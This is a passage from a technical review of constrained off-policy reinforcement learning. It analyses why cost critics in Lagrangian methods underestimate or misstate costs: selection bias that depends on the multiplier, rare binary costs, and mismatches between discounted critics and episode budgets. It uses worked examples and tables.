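Wu and colleagues ran several off-policy algorithms with 1, 10 and 20 training updates per environment step. For the algorithms they compared with their own, more updates improved reward but not constraint satisfaction. This does not rule out slow tracking. More updates should help the critic catch up faster, but they can also change the policy more often, so the critic may remain just as far behind.

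A more direct test would be to freeze the policy and keep training the critic on new episodes. The bias should disappear if the critic was only slow to catch up with the policy, so any bias that remained would have another cause, such as the network or the way the algorithm computes the training targets. Neither paper reports this test, so the on-policy measurements show that the critics underestimated cost but don't explain why.

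### Selection pressure depends on the multiplier

Wu and colleagues apply the minimisation inequality whenever λ is above zero, as if the policy minimised only predicted cost. But the policy minimises λQ_c − Q_r, and in SAC the objective also includes an entropy term that keeps the policy partly random. How strongly the policy favours actions whose cost is underestimated therefore depends on λ and on the errors in predicted reward.

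Suppose several actions have the same true reward and the same true cost. If the errors in the two critics are independent and normal, with standard deviations σ_r for reward and σ_c for cost, the critic underestimates the cost of the chosen action by an average of

mλσ_c²/√(λ²σ_c² + σ_r²),

where m is 0.56 for two actions and 1.54 for ten. With both standard deviations equal to 2, the deficits are as follows.

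| λ | Deficit with two actions | Deficit with ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 3.02 |

At λ = 0, the policy ignores predicted cost, so it does not tend to select actions whose cost is underestimated. As λ grows, the deficit approaches 1.1 and 3.1, the values from the example in which only cost mattered. These are the errors from a single choice, before bootstrapping accumulates them.

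The cost bias can be positive if the two critics' errors are correlated. Both critics may tend to overestimate the same actions, for example because reward and cost both increase with a robot's speed. At λ = 0, the policy picks the action with the highest predicted reward, and the cost of that action is then likely to be overestimated too. With two actions and an error correlation of 0.5, the cost bias is +0.56 at λ = 0, zero at λ = 0.5 and −0.56 at λ = 1.

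Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, repeat the argument that the Lagrangian objective favours overestimated rewards and underestimated costs. Their algorithm also uses predicted costs to choose exploratory actions. In unsafe regions, it looks for a direction that improves both an optimistic estimate of reward and an optimistic (low) estimate of cost. They warn that this does not effectively control the cost incurred during data collection when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training. An underestimate can therefore lead to unsafe behaviour during exploration as well as in the final policy.

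### Bias at different values of the multiplier

*Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the difficulty of estimating costs off-policy to changes in the multiplier. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that the direction of the critic's bias can change with λ, so a correction that always pushes estimates in the same direction cannot work throughout training.

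To illustrate this, they trained SAC for 200,000 steps on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward under a speed restriction. For each of four values of λ (0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1), they compared three ways of combining two cost critics, which were taking the lower prediction, the higher prediction or the average.

The critics overestimated cost at λ = 0 and underestimated it at the three positive values. The plot axes extend to about +300 for λ = 0 and to about −600 for the other settings. Axis limits are only a rough guide to the size of a bias, but these are large compared with the cost limits of 20 to 152 on the paper's five other speed-restricted tasks.

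The change of sign shows that cost critics do not always underestimate. Correlated errors would also produce this change, since faster movement on this task tends to bring both more reward and more cost. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this correlation, so it is only a possible explanation.

Their analysis defines the bias using the next action that maximises predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost. As λ approaches infinity, this becomes the action with the lowest predicted cost, the case the minimisation inequality covers. Their theorem assumes that all actions have the same true reward and the same true cost, the condition under which Thrun and Schwartz found the largest selection effect.

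The Hopper experiment supports the claim that bias depends on the value of λ. It does not show that fluctuations in λ make the critic worse, because each comparison used a single setting. That part of the diagnosis is still plausible, because when λ changes, the policy changes too, and the critic must then learn the new policy's cost from targets that still contain predictions learned under the old one.

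In a separate experiment on two other tasks, Zhang and colleagues let λ vary and replaced their adaptive combination of critics with a plain average. They report that the learning curves then fluctuated markedly. This offers indirect support, but it does not isolate the effect of a changing multiplier either, because the experiment changed how the critics computed their targets rather than how much λ moved.

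### Feedback between the bias and the multiplier

If selection pressure depends on λ, updating λ from the critic's estimates should create a feedback loop. This is an inference from the formulas above, and none of these papers tests it directly. When the policy exceeds the budget, λ rises and the policy selects more strongly for low predicted cost. The critic then underestimates cost more, which slows the rise in λ or reverses it. As λ falls, selection pressure weakens and the estimates become more accurate.

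In the earlier example, the best attainable reward is 10√J and the policy settles at a true cost of 25/λ². Suppose that the bias after bootstrapping is −10λ/√(1 + λ²). With a budget of 25, the estimated cost equals the budget at λ = 0.89, where the critic underestimates the cost by 6.6 and the true cost is 31.6. With an accurate critic, λ would settle at 1. The bias formula gives −7.1 at that point. If the bias stayed at −7.1 as λ changed, the true cost would settle at 32.1, so the feedback reduces the violation only slightly in this example.

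In this model, selection alone cannot drive the multiplier to zero and keep it there. The selection bias is zero at λ = 0, so the critic estimates the cost correctly and λ rises again if the constraint is violated. The model also has only one equilibrium, because increasing λ lowers the true cost and makes the bias more negative, so the estimate always falls. A critic that underestimates for another reason, such as a failure to learn about rare costs, may still do so at λ = 0, and λ can then stay at zero despite a violation.

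The model assumes that the critic's bias adjusts as soon as λ changes. In practice, low predictions remain in the critic, and in the target network if there is one, until further training corrects them. λ can therefore keep falling after the selection pressure has weakened, and the policy's cost can rise further above the budget. Once training corrects the predictions, the critic's estimates exceed the budget and λ rises again, which restores the pressure towards underestimation. This delay could produce repeated swings in cost instead of a modest, lasting bias.

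## Underestimation from rare binary costs

Safety benchmarks often assign a cost of 1 to a few steps and 0 to the rest. Many training runs start with λ at or near zero. When λ is zero, selection bias disappears because predicted cost has no effect on the policy, but a critic trained on few steps with cost 1 can still underestimate cost.

### What rarity does to a squared-error critic

Rarity alone does not bias a critic trained with squared error, because the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the targets. If a state leads to a cost of 1 once in 1,000 visits, the best prediction is 0.001. With absolute error, the best prediction would be the median, which is 0.

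*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* trains its cost predictor with a loss that is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones. If the switch comes at an error of 1, costs of 0 and 1 stay in the squared range, so the best prediction is the true mean. But if the rare cost is 10, the best prediction is still about 0.001, a tenth of the true mean. Gradient clipping has a similar effect when it shrinks the large updates that costly transitions produce.

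With limited data, estimates can be right on average even though most of them are too low. Suppose the critic is trained on 500 visits to the state from the first example. About 61% of such datasets contain no cost, so the estimate is 0. In the other 39%, the estimate is at least 0.002, twice the true value. Zhang, Tang and Yao (2017) describe a related asymmetry in values learned by bootstrapping. The distribution of these estimates can be skewed, which makes underestimation and overestimation unequally likely, and the imbalance can vary greatly between actions.

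The dual update averages predictions over many states, which removes most of this skew. Across 1,000 such states with 500 visits each, the training data contain about 500 costs, give or take 22, so the average prediction is probably within a few percent of the truth, though errors in individual states remain. If the critic learned each state separately, it would predict no risk in about 600 states and too much in the rest. The policy would then favour the states that appear safe, so rare costs can cause underestimation indirectly, by making the critic noisier.

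Omura, Osa and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetric Q-learning*, tried to reduce the skew itself. They added zero-mean noise to the critic's targets to bring its errors closer to a normal distribution, which improved sample efficiency on robot control tasks. Because the noise does not change the targets' mean, it can help a critic learn faster but cannot correct a lasting bias. They tested this on rewards, not costs.

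### Why early estimates are often low

When a new critic's outputs start near zero, its initial bias is almost as large as the true cost. But the safety critic in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) was too pessimistic at the start of training and predicted that most actions would fail. One possible reason is that a network that predicts a probability through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, typically starts near 0.5.

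The critic moves away from its initial predictions faster when it trains on costs more often. If one transition in 1,000 is costly, a batch of 256 contains no costs about 77% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 contains none about 37% of the time. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses batches of 1,000 for its safety critic and 256 for its other networks. Batches without costs make learning slow and uneven, but they do not bias the average, because the other batches contain more than their share of costs. One cost in a batch of 256 is almost four times the true rate.

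Batches without costly transitions are unlikely to explain underestimation on the standard benchmarks. A policy exactly on the Safety Gym budget incurs a cost in 2.5% of its steps, so a batch of 256 contains about six costly transitions on average, and only about one batch in 650 contains none. Such batches are a more serious problem when the budget is very strict or the policy has become much safer than it was.

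*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes this problem in a simulated walking robot. As the robot improves, failures become rare in the training data, and the critic may lose its learned ability to predict them. If the critic's estimate drives the dual update, this could undo earlier progress, because a falling estimate would lower λ and let costs rise again.

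Bootstrapping delays learning further. Suppose a cost of 1 is certain to occur 20 steps from now, γ = 0.99, and the critic closes 10% of the gap to its target in each round of training. The prediction for the costly step is halfway to its true value after seven rounds. The prediction 20 steps earlier should be 0.82, but it is still below 0.001 after 100 rounds and takes about 210 rounds to reach half of 0.82.

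A slowly updated target network adds to the delay. In Li and colleagues' navigation experiments, γ is 0.975 and each update moves the target network 0.5% of the way towards the critic. Even a critic that fitted every target exactly would need about 5,500 of these updates to halve its initial shortfall.

This delay affects the average prediction equally for rare and frequent costs. If the training states match those the policy visits, each round of exact training sets the average prediction to the average cost plus γ times the previous average prediction. The average prediction therefore rises at the same pace for any two cost signals with the same average. Rare costs slow learning because the critic needs more data to identify the states that precede them. If one transition in 1,000 incurs a cost, 10,000 transitions contain only about ten costs, and the estimated cost rate has a relative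 standard error of 32%. If half of the transitions incurred a cost, the relative standard error would be 1%.

### Bias measurements on navigation tasks

Li and colleagues measured cost bias by comparing the critics' predictions with the costs recorded in evaluation episodes. They trained each algorithm with ten random seeds on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which a point robot or a car reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes an object. The budget was 10 per 400-step episode, which again allows a cost in 2.5% of steps.

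Early in training, the critics underestimated cost and the policies exceeded the budget in both training and test episodes. The bias of COX-Q, the paper's own algorithm, later converged to zero, while the other off-policy algorithms were either too conservative or unstable.

Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is the major bottleneck when costs are sparse, rather than exploration. On the navigation tasks, COX-Q performed about as well without its exploration strategy. The conflicts between reward and cost that this strategy resolves arose less than 10% of the time in the first 200,000 steps.

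The evidence that underestimation caused the violations is weaker, because it rests on timing. Early policies tend to have high costs, and a critic that starts near zero needs time to learn them. Underestimation and violations could therefore occur together even if neither caused the other. The multiplier λ also started at only 0.001, so it would have taken time to rise even with an accurate critic.

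The penalty weight in COX-Q does support their conclusion. It increases by ten times the amount by which estimated cost exceeds the budget, even before λ grows. An accurate critic would have triggered this penalty immediately, so low estimates could explain why the early violations continued. Repeating the runs with measured costs instead of the critic's estimate in both the penalty weight and the dual update would be a stronger test.

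Wu and colleagues saw a similar problem with an estimate designed to overestimate cost. Their algorithm trains several cost critics and adds a multiple of the standard deviation of their predictions to the average. This upper bound overestimated cost early in training on Hopper but not on PointButton2. In a footnote, they attribute the difference to PointButton2's sparse costs, which make the values harder to learn.

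An upper bound based on disagreement between the critics gives little protection when none of them has learned about the cost yet. If six critics predict values between 0.1 and 0.3 when the true value is 3, adding half their standard deviation gives a bound of only about 0.25. Without the added term, the algorithm did not find a policy within the budget on PointButton2 or CarButton1 by the end of training, which suggests that underestimation on these tasks can continue beyond the early phase.

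A critic can still rank actions usefully when costs are sparse. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* tested this in simulated StarCraft battles, where the cost comes from lost units. With a fixed multiplier that weighted cost as much as reward, the agents incurred less than half the cost of agents trained to ignore it, and won more often. The method rescales cost advantages before the policy update, so this result suggests that the critic ranked actions usefully but does not test whether its estimates were too high or too low.

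### Speed as a cost and speeding as a cost

Results on speed-restricted robots can be misleading because papers define the cost differently. Wu and colleagues set the cost equal to the robot's speed, while Li and colleagues set it to 1 for each step above a speed limit and 0 otherwise.

For example, a robot might have a speed limit of 2.0 metres per second and a speed that varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second.

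| Average speed | Cost per step if cost is speed | Cost per step if cost is speeding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.023 |
| 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.16 |
| 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

At an average speed of 1.90, 100 independent steps estimate the average speed with a standard error of only 0.005, but in about 10% of such samples the robot never exceeds the limit, so the estimated speeding cost is zero. Between the first two rows, the speed cost rises by less than 3%, while the speeding cost rises sevenfold. The critic has to learn this steep change from few examples. At speeds well below the limit, the immediate speeding cost is also zero for all similar actions, so it gives the policy no gradient.

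Binary costs can be common early in training and become rare later. A robot that always runs above the speed limit incurs a cost at every step, so the critic has plenty of examples at first, but they become scarce as the policy slows down.

The two definitions also limit different behavior. A budget on total speed lets the robot briefly exceed 2.0 if it is slow enough the rest of the time. A budget on speeding limits the number of steps above 2.0, however slowly the robot moves otherwise.

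Wu and colleagues used 20 training updates per environment step on most tasks. Li and colleagues used one, because they found that a high update ratio quickly made the policy too conservative with binary costs. They attribute Wu and colleagues' success with 20 updates to dense costs. This explanation is incomplete, because Wu and colleagues also used 20 updates on PointButton2, whose costs they call sparse.

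Replacing a binary cost with a dense one can help early in training. In driving simulations, Li and colleagues found that costs based on time to collision and on the risk around the vehicle sped up early learning, but led to worse final performance than a simple cost for crashes and serious rule violations. They suggest that the dense costs cover only some kinds of danger. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) also trains its critic on a continuous signal in one experiment, to capture impending failure. If a dense cost replaces the original one in the constraint, the designer must also choose a new budget.

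### How λ changes during training

A critic that learns slowly can cause violations first and excess conservatism later, even if it has no lasting bias. Suppose again that the best attainable reward is 10√J up to a cost of 60, with d = 25 and η = 0.01. Both λ and the critic's estimate start at zero. Before each dual update, the critic closes 2% of the gap between its estimate and the true cost.

| Dual updates | Estimated cost | λ | True cost after the policy adapts |
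|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 | 0 | 60 |
| 27 | 25.2 | 0.002 | 60 |
| 41 | 33.8 | 0.70 | 50.4 |
| 45 | 34.0 | 1.07 | 21.8 |
| 67 | 25.1 | 2.06 | 5.9 |

For the first 26 updates, the critic's estimate is below the budget, so λ stays at zero. The true cost starts to fall only at update 41. With an accurate critic, the true cost would be down to 27 after three updates. By update 45, the policy is within the budget, but the critic's estimate is still above it, so λ keeps rising. At update 67, the policy uses less than a quarter of the budget.

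The floor at zero on λ shortens the early phase. Without it, the first 26 updates would have lowered λ to −2.9, and later updates would have had to reverse this before any penalty applied. Starting λ at a higher value helps little. If λ starts at 1, the correct value in this example, the low estimates reduce it to zero within five updates.

### Remedies for rare costs

Giving the critic examples before it influences the policy can keep its estimates from starting too low. *Recovery RL* pretrains its safety critic for 10,000 steps. In a task where a car has to avoid traps, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* instead added 1,000 transitions labelled safe or unsafe to the replay buffer before training. This lowered failure rates for its own method and for every baseline. The experiment measured failures, so it does not show how much the critic's bias changed.

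Another approach is to predict the immediate cost as a binary event. Hogewind and colleagues trained their model of the environment to predict the probability that a step is unsafe, but their cost critic still used squared error and was too biased to update λ.

Ju and colleagues train a critic to predict whether the robot will avoid failure for the next H steps. The labels come from recorded trajectories, so information about a failure does not have to spread backwards one step at a time. The critic is trained with cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities. In its basic form, cross-entropy has the true probability as its best prediction, as squared error does, but it responds more strongly to unexpected failures. If a critic with a sigmoid output predicts a failure probability of 0.001 and a failure occurs, the gradient at the sigmoid's input is hundreds of times larger than with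 squared error.

A failure probability cannot replace the cost estimate in every dual update. For example, the algorithm cannot determine from a 30% chance of at least one unsafe step whether the expected number of unsafe steps is above 25. Ju and colleagues use their critic to correct the robot's actions, without a Lagrange multiplier.

Li and colleagues instead learn the distribution of future costs. Each of their critics predicts 32 quantiles, points that divide the distribution into parts of known probability. The critics still underestimated costs early on, but the bias later converged to zero. One of the less successful algorithms in the comparison also used quantile critics, so learning the distribution is not enough on its own.

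Quantiles can miss a rare cost completely. The highest of 32 evenly spaced quantiles is at the 98.4% level. If a cost of 1 occurs with 1% probability, all 32 quantiles are correctly zero, and so is their average, although the true mean is 0.01. In practice, quantile losses are often smoothed, which can let some of the rare cost affect the predictions.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads a cost recorded at the point of failure over the earlier steps of the trajectory. A model predicts the trajectory's total cost after each step, and the change in that prediction becomes the step's new cost. The total stays the same, so the same policies satisfy an undiscounted budget, but a discounted critic would give a different estimate. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 that occurs 100 steps from now has a discounted value of 0.37, or 0.63 if it is spread evenly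 over those steps. The method is for training from a fixed dataset, where the agent does not collect new costs as λ changes.

An algorithm can also sample costly transitions more often, but this raises the predicted cost unless the algorithm corrects for it. If it samples them 20 times as often as other transitions, the critic's best prediction for a state that leads to a cost once in 1,000 visits rises from 0.001 to about 0.02. Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of each batch from each buffer. They expect this to help keep the critic's probabilities accurate, but a fixed share can also distort them. If 1% of the data is unsafe and half of each batch comes from the unsafe buffer, a state with a true failure probability of 1% gets a prediction of about 50%, before any other weighting. Overestimating the cost this way makes a safety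 filter cautious, but it would make λ much too high.

Prioritised experience replay samples transitions with large prediction errors more often and compensates by giving them less weight in the update. Li and colleagues propose it for sparse costs, along with hindsight experience replay, which relabels stored episodes with different goals, but they did not test either.

Li and Okhrin (2025) tested prioritised replay in SAC with a Lagrange multiplier in *Learning to Drive Ethically*. Their simulated car drove through scenarios recorded in real traffic. The cost combined the probability and severity of collisions, and was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes. The sampling priority combined the errors of the reward and cost critics, giving the larger error more weight. The weights that compensate for oversampling high-priority transitions take full effect only as training proceeds,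 so oversampling may raise cost estimates early on, when a new critic's estimates are likely to be too low.

With a cost limit of 1.0, the full agent converged to a policy within the limit, but the version without prioritised replay did not. Li and Okhrin then evaluated the agents on 75 new scenarios. When they trained the agents to reduce risk to all road users under the strictest limit of 0.6, the average risk to others was 0.071 with prioritised replay and 0.165 without it. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.074 and 0.135 respectively.

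An agent that used prioritised replay but had no memory of earlier observations also failed to meet the limit consistently, so prioritised replay was not sufficient by itself. The experiment does not show that prioritised replay reduces underestimation of binary costs, because the cost was continuous and Li and Okhrin did not measure the critic's bias. The improvement could have come from a better ranking of actions instead.

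## Discounted critics and undiscounted episode budgets

Even a perfectly accurate cost critic can move λ in the wrong direction, because the budget usually limits the undiscounted cost of a whole episode, while the critic predicts the discounted cost that follows a single state. Under common benchmark settings, these two quantities differ by a factor of about ten.

### Three quantities called expected cost

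For an episode with steps 0 to T − 1, papers use the name "expected cost" for three quantities:

- the episode total, which is the expected value of c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{T−1}
- the start-state cost, which is the expected value of c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …
- the state average, which is the mean of the critic's predictions over many states, taken from the current policy's episodes or from a replay buffer

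Designers usually set the budget for the episode total, but a critic-driven dual update usually compares that budget with an average over states. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) defines its constraint with the start-state cost but enforces it on an average over states. Li and colleagues write the constraint itself as an average over states.

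Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 1 with probability p at every step. At γ = 0.99, an accurate critic that includes costs past the end of the episode predicts p + 0.99p + 0.99²p + … = 100p in every state. If the dual update compares this with the budget d = 25, λ stops changing at p = 0.25. The policy then incurs a cost of 250 per 1,000-step episode, ten times the budget. The formula J = d/m also gives 250, because the critic's estimate is a tenth of the episode total (m = 0.1). If the policy's episode cost is below 250 even without a penalty, λ falls to zero.

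### Converting the budget

The usual fix is to convert d into the critic's units. The result is the nominal budget:

d_nominal = d(1 − γ^T)/(T(1 − γ)).

Li and colleagues credit this formula to Liu and colleagues and apply it to every off-policy method in their experiments. The derivation assumes that the expected cost is the same at every step. A policy exactly on budget then incurs an expected cost of d/T per step, and its start-state cost is (d/T)(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)). The sum equals (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which gives the formula. For T = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and d = 25, the nominal budget is 2.5.

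Liu and colleagues call the converted number a "state-wise threshold", but it is not the cost allowed in a single step, which is only 0.025.

The navigation tasks of Li and colleagues have an episode budget of 10 over 400 steps, which gives a nominal budget of 1.0 at γ = 0.975. Each simulation step is 2.5 times as long as in the original tasks. The lower discount factor therefore gives about the same effective horizon in simulated time, since 40 long steps last as long as 100 short ones.

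Liu and colleagues state the assumption of equal cost at every step but do not test it. It may be roughly right for a robot that moves among hazards throughout the episode. If the task never ends, the state average needs only the weaker assumption that the states in the batch follow the policy's long-run state distribution. The next state then has the same distribution as the current one. If the average prediction is V and the average cost per step is p, then V = p + γV, so V = p/(1 − γ), however the costs are distributed over time. Real episodes have a beginning and an end, so the timing of costs does matter in them.

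### When costs come early or late

In a hypothetical case, two policies each cost exactly 25 per 1,000-step episode. One incurs all its costs in the first 25 steps and the other in the last 25. The critic uses γ = 0.99, is accurate, and counts no costs after the episode ends.

For early costs, the start-state cost is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^24 = (1 − 0.99^25)/0.01 = 22.2. For late costs, each cost comes 975 steps later, so the sum is multiplied by 0.99^975, or about 0.00006, which gives 0.001.

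The state average is the total that all costs add to the predictions along the episode, divided by the number of states. A cost at step k adds 1 to the prediction at step k, 0.99 to the prediction one step earlier, and so on back to step 0. Its total is (1 − 0.99^(k+1))/0.01, which is 1 for a cost at step 0, 22.2 at step 24 and almost 100 at step 999. Over 1,000 states, the 25 early costs add about 300 in all, or 0.30 per state, and the 25 late costs add almost 2,500, or about 2.5 per state.

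The last two columns of the table show where λ would settle under a nominal budget of 2.5 if the policy kept the timing of its unsafe steps but changed their number.

| Timing of the costs | Start-state cost | State average | Episode total where λ settles, start-state signal | Episode total where λ settles, state-average signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first step | 22.2 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 80 |
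| Evenly spread | 2.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 28 |
| Up to the last step | 0.001 | 2.5 | 633 | 25 |

If λ follows the start-state cost, a policy that incurs its costs early appears to be almost nine times over budget, and λ rises until only two or three unsafe steps remain, which is too conservative. Late costs lead to violations, because the policy could be unsafe for the last 633 steps of an episode before its estimated cost reached the nominal budget.

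If λ follows the state average, early costs lead to violations instead. The policy can then incur about 80 costs per episode, more than three times the budget, although late costs are counted correctly. Under these assumptions, the state average never makes the policy too cautious. A cost on the last step adds the most to the predictions, and the amount it adds matches the conversion formula exactly. Earlier costs add less, so λ settles with the episode cost at or above the intended budget.

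### Time limits and early termination

Many critics' estimates include costs from after the end of an episode, which the episode budget does not count. When an episode stops only because it has reached its time limit, the training target still includes the critic's prediction for the next state. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) train their critics this way in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, leaving out the prediction only when the environment truly terminates.

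When costs are evenly spread, bootstrapping at the time limit helps because it raises the state average from 2.25 to the intended 2.5. It can hurt when costs come late. Suppose a robot enters a hazard zone at step 975 and would stay there indefinitely. The critic predicts a cost of 100 for every state inside the zone, so bootstrapping raises the state average from 2.5 to 12.4. λ increases even though the episode total is exactly 25.

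How the critic treats time limits matters more when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.999, the formula gives a nominal budget of 15.8 for 1,000-step episodes. Suppose costs are evenly spread. If the critic bootstraps at the time limit, it predicts 1,000p, and λ settles when the episode total is 15.8. If the critic stops at the time limit, its prediction averages only 368p across states, and λ settles when the episode total is 43. The same formula can make one program too conservative and cause another to violate its cost limit.

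Episodes that end early cause a different mismatch, because the formula needs a single value of T. FSRL, a library that includes Liu and colleagues' algorithm, uses the maximum episode length. Suppose the maximum is 1,000 steps, but every episode ends after 200 and the critic counts no costs beyond that point. At γ = 0.99 the state average is 57p, so λ settles when p = 0.044. The policy then incurs a cost of about 9 per episode, although the budget is 25.

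Liu and colleagues released the code *cvpo-safe-rl* (2022) with their paper, and its notes recommend a fixed episode length because episode costs could otherwise be unstable. The accompanying environments end an episode only at the step limit. The fixed length makes the conversion more reliable on the benchmark but does not help on a task where a crash ends the episode.

### States from earlier policies

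The average over states also depends on which policy visited them. An accurate critic predicts the cost the current policy would incur from each state in a replay buffer, including any that policy never reaches.

Suppose the nominal budget is 2.5, and early policies stayed in open areas where the critic now predicts a cost of 0.5. The current policy drives through a crowded area where the critic predicts 4. If half of the buffer comes from each area, the average prediction is 2.25, which is below the budget, so λ falls even though the current policy's own average is 4, or about 40 costs per episode against a budget of 25.

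The error can also go the other way. Suppose the current policy has learned to avoid hazards and the average prediction over its states is 1, but 40% of the buffer consists of old states near hazards, where the average is 6. The average over the whole buffer is 3, so λ keeps rising although the policy is well within budget.

Li, Kim and Herbert train for 1 million steps with a buffer of 1 million transitions on four of their seven tasks, so the buffer still holds the earliest episodes at the end of training. States from those episodes would affect a critic-driven dual update, but they do not affect λ in their method, which uses measured episode costs.

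The released code for *CAL* (Wu et al., 2024) updates λ using both states and actions from the replay buffer. The critic therefore estimates the cost of taking an old action once and then following the current policy. This may reduce selection bias slightly, because the current policy did not choose that action for its low predicted cost. It also makes the estimate depend on what earlier policies did.

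Averaging only over recent states would reduce the mismatch. Li and colleagues already average measured costs over a recent part of the buffer. They use this average to limit exploration, but they update λ from the critics' estimates.

### Which programs convert the budget

Published papers and code usually convert the budget when a critic's estimate determines λ. The table also includes the soft actor-critic code in OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. That code needs no conversion because it updates λ from measured episode costs.

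| Paper or code | Signal for λ | Budget in the update of λ |
|---|---|---|
| *cvpo-safe-rl*, off-policy Lagrangian baselines | Cost critic | Converted |
| FSRL, Liu and colleagues' algorithm | Cost critic | Converted |
| Li and colleagues, all off-policy methods | Cost critic | Converted |
| *CAL*, Safety Gym tasks | Cost critics | Converted if the cost discount is below 1 |
| *CAL*, other tasks | Cost critics | As the user enters it |
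| Li, Kim and Herbert | Measured episode costs | Undiscounted, with the excess rescaled |
| OmniSafe, soft actor-critic | Measured episode costs | Undiscounted |

Code that leaves the budget unconverted may still be correct, because the user may have already stated the budget in discounted units. In Wu and colleagues' tasks where speed is the cost, a limit of 100 means an average speed of 0.1 if it applies to the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps, but about 1 if it applies to a discounted cost at γ = 0.99. Readers can't tell from the number alone which one the designer meant, so they need both the limit and its units to compare papers.

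Li, Kim and Herbert reimplemented Wu and colleagues' algorithm as a baseline and used a converted budget on all seven tasks, which they list among their departures from the released code. The baseline still ended over budget in 13 of 35 runs. This suggests that conversion is not sufficient for safety, but the cause of the overruns is unclear because the reimplementation also changed the critic networks and the treatment of episode endings, and the critics may have had other errors.

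### Other ways to match the units

Cost can also have its own discount factor. Hogewind and colleagues use 0.995 for cost and 0.99 for reward. Their agent performs each action twice, so the cost critic's effective horizon is about 200 decisions, or 400 simulation steps, while the reward critic's is about 200 simulation steps. They update λ from measured episode costs, so the cost discount factor affects only the policy update. They do not test equal discount factors for comparison.

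A critic-driven dual update still requires a conversion when the cost discount factor is higher. With γ = 0.995, 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, the nominal budget is 5.0. The start-state cost becomes less sensitive to timing, since 25 late costs now count as 0.18 instead of 0.001. For early costs, however, the state average rises only from 0.30 to 0.31 while the nominal budget doubles, so the same policy appears even further below its limit.

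Separate discount factors also change how the policy trades reward against cost. A cost 200 decisions ahead keeps 37% of its weight, while a reward at the same distance keeps only 13%. Relative to reward, the policy therefore penalises that cost 2.7 times as heavily as an immediate one. A designer may want this, but no single value of λ can cancel the effect at every distance.

An undiscounted critic, with γ = 1, predicts the remaining cost of the episode. Its prediction for the start state can be compared directly with the episode budget, but its average over all steps understates the episode total. If a policy incurs a cost of 25 spread evenly over the episode, the remaining cost falls from 25 at the start to almost zero at the end, and the average is 12.5. Comparing that average with a budget of 25 would allow an episode total of about 50. The critic also needs the remaining time as an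 input, because the same position has a different remaining cost at step 10 than at step 900.

*CAL* has a setting for undiscounted cost, in which the code does not convert the budget. On Safety Gym tasks, however, the code adds the next state's prediction to the target even at the end of an episode, so with γ = 1 and a steady cost, the predictions would grow without limit.

Without discounting, bootstrapping errors accumulate over more steps. An error of 0.05 per target adds up to 5 at γ = 0.99, but to about 50 at the start of an undiscounted 1,000-step episode. Each is twice the corresponding budget (2.5 discounted, 25 undiscounted), so the relative error is the same if the error per target does not change. In practice, the error per target may well increase, because the critic has to learn larger and more variable totals.

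An average-cost method instead limits the long-run cost per step. For 1,000-step episodes with a budget of 25, the limit is 0.025 per step. The critic predicts how far future costs will exceed or fall short of the long-run average, so it needs no discounting. *ACPO* (2023) develops a practical algorithm for average-cost constraints. It builds on CPO but needs a new performance bound, which depends on how thoroughly a policy mixes its visits to different states.

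Average cost suits tasks that continue indefinitely, but it can misrepresent a finite episode. The robot that enters a hazard zone at step 975 and stays there has a long-run average cost of 1 per step, even though its first 1,000 steps cost only 25. If the calculation includes the reset after each episode, the average is 0.025 again. When episode lengths vary, a limit per step also differs from a limit per episode.

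Measured episode totals avoid these conversions. They are in the same units as the budget, weight early and late costs equally, and remain correct when episodes end early. If the algorithm uses only recent episodes, the totals also describe a policy close to the current one. However, they are noisy, and the algorithm must wait for episodes to finish.

### What correcting λ leaves unchanged

A correct signal for λ does not change how much weight the policy update gives to distant costs. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for Safe Policy Optimization, another algorithm library, lists γ = 0.99 for the library's algorithms based on PPO and TRPO. At that discount, a cost 500 steps away has less than 1% of its full weight.

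Suppose that at step 0 the agent can gain 1 unit of reward by choosing a route that leads to 25 unsafe steps at the end of the episode. The critic correctly assigns this choice an extra discounted cost of 0.0012, so λ would have to exceed about 800 to make the agent refuse. If λ follows measured costs, it rises while the policy is over budget, but this also increases the penalty on immediate costs. At λ = 800, the agent would give up to 800 units of reward to avoid one unsafe step now. The policy might meet its budget by avoiding immediate risks that are easy to avoid while still taking the distant one.

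The problem is much smaller if the agent can still avoid the danger later. At step 900, the same 25 costs have a discounted value of 10.5, so a multiplier of about 0.1 is enough for them to outweigh one unit of reward. Discounting is therefore most harmful when an early action commits the agent to costs more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps later.

A higher cost discount addresses this. At γ = 0.995, the choice at step 0 has a discounted cost of 0.18, and the agent refuses the route once λ exceeds 5.6. An undiscounted critic would assign the choice its full cost of 25, so a multiplier of 0.04 would be enough. Hogewind and colleagues combine a higher cost discount with measured episode costs, which is sensible because each corrects a different part of the problem.

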